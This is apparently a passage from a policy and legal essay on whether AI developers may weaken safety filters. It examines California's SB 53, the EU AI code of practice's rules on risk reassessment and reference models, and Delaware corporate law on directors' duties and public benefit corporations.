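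New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

### What the EU code says about rivals' models

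According to the European Commission, the safety chapter of the EU code concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Following it is voluntary, but companies that don't must show another way of meeting the AI Act's requirements. A developer that follows the code may proceed with a model only if it determines that the serious, large-scale risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. This wording covers the developer's own model and makes no exception for cases where a competitor is reckless.

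The EU's timing is stricter than California's. If removing the filter would materially undermine the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the developer must reassess the risk and update its report before making the change available. It must also explain how and why it updated the report, and give the unredacted version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming the update.

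The code does let a developer reduce its testing and reporting work by comparing its model with another one, but the other model has to qualify as a "safe reference model". The developer must know enough about that model to assess its risks, and must have no reasonable grounds to think those risks unacceptable. A developer will seldom know that much about a competitor's model. It might if the competitor has published the weights, but a model that freely helps people make biological weapons would still be a poor candidate.

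The code's rules on theft are the only ones that clearly allow weaker protection because of someone else's model. A developer needn't apply the code's security measures to a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model. A frontier developer's best model will rarely qualify, and the exemption doesn't cover filters.

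A determined developer could still try to cite rivals' models in its ordinary risk assessment. The code describes biological risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people, and it suggests studying what other models on the market can do. The developer might argue that a rival has already lowered those barriers. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept the argument, without a clear answer in the code.

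### Whether directors ever have to weaken a safeguard

American law almost never requires executives to weaken a safeguard for shareholders' sake, though executives sometimes suggest that it does. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large companies, presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A shareholder who challenges a decision has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest. Showing that another choice would have earned more isn't enough.

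Courts in other states apply similar rules. In the 1968 Illinois case *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs complained that the baseball team was losing money because its president refused to install lights for night games. He was apparently worried about the effect on the neighborhood. The court would not interfere, noting that a declining neighborhood could hurt the team too. A board that keeps an expensive filter could defend itself much more easily, by pointing to lawsuits, regulators and the company's reputation.

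In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled against the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had adopted a defense against eBay to protect the site's public-service culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit corporation can't openly pursue a policy that isn't meant to increase its value for stockholders. This gives boards of ordinary companies a legal incentive to describe safeguards as good business, even when their main reason is moral.

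Directors' duties are more likely to require a safeguard than to forbid one. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, for allegedly making no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. Directors also can't knowingly break the law to increase profits, and SB 53 requires a large developer that promises a filter in its framework to keep that promise until it changes the framework.

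Directors of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic have even more freedom. Delaware law protects them when they balance profit against the public interest, as long as the decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. OpenAI's directors have less freedom to consider profit. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that on safety and security matters they would have to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

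These rules protect directors who keep a safeguard, but they do little to stop directors from removing one. Only stockholders can sue to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's duty to balance the interests, and they need to own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. The people a weaker filter would endanger can't sue to enforce that duty. Stockholders who want higher profits can sell their shares or try to replace the board. That pressure may be a real business reason to weaken a safeguard, but the developer would have to show it with evidence, like any other commercial harm.
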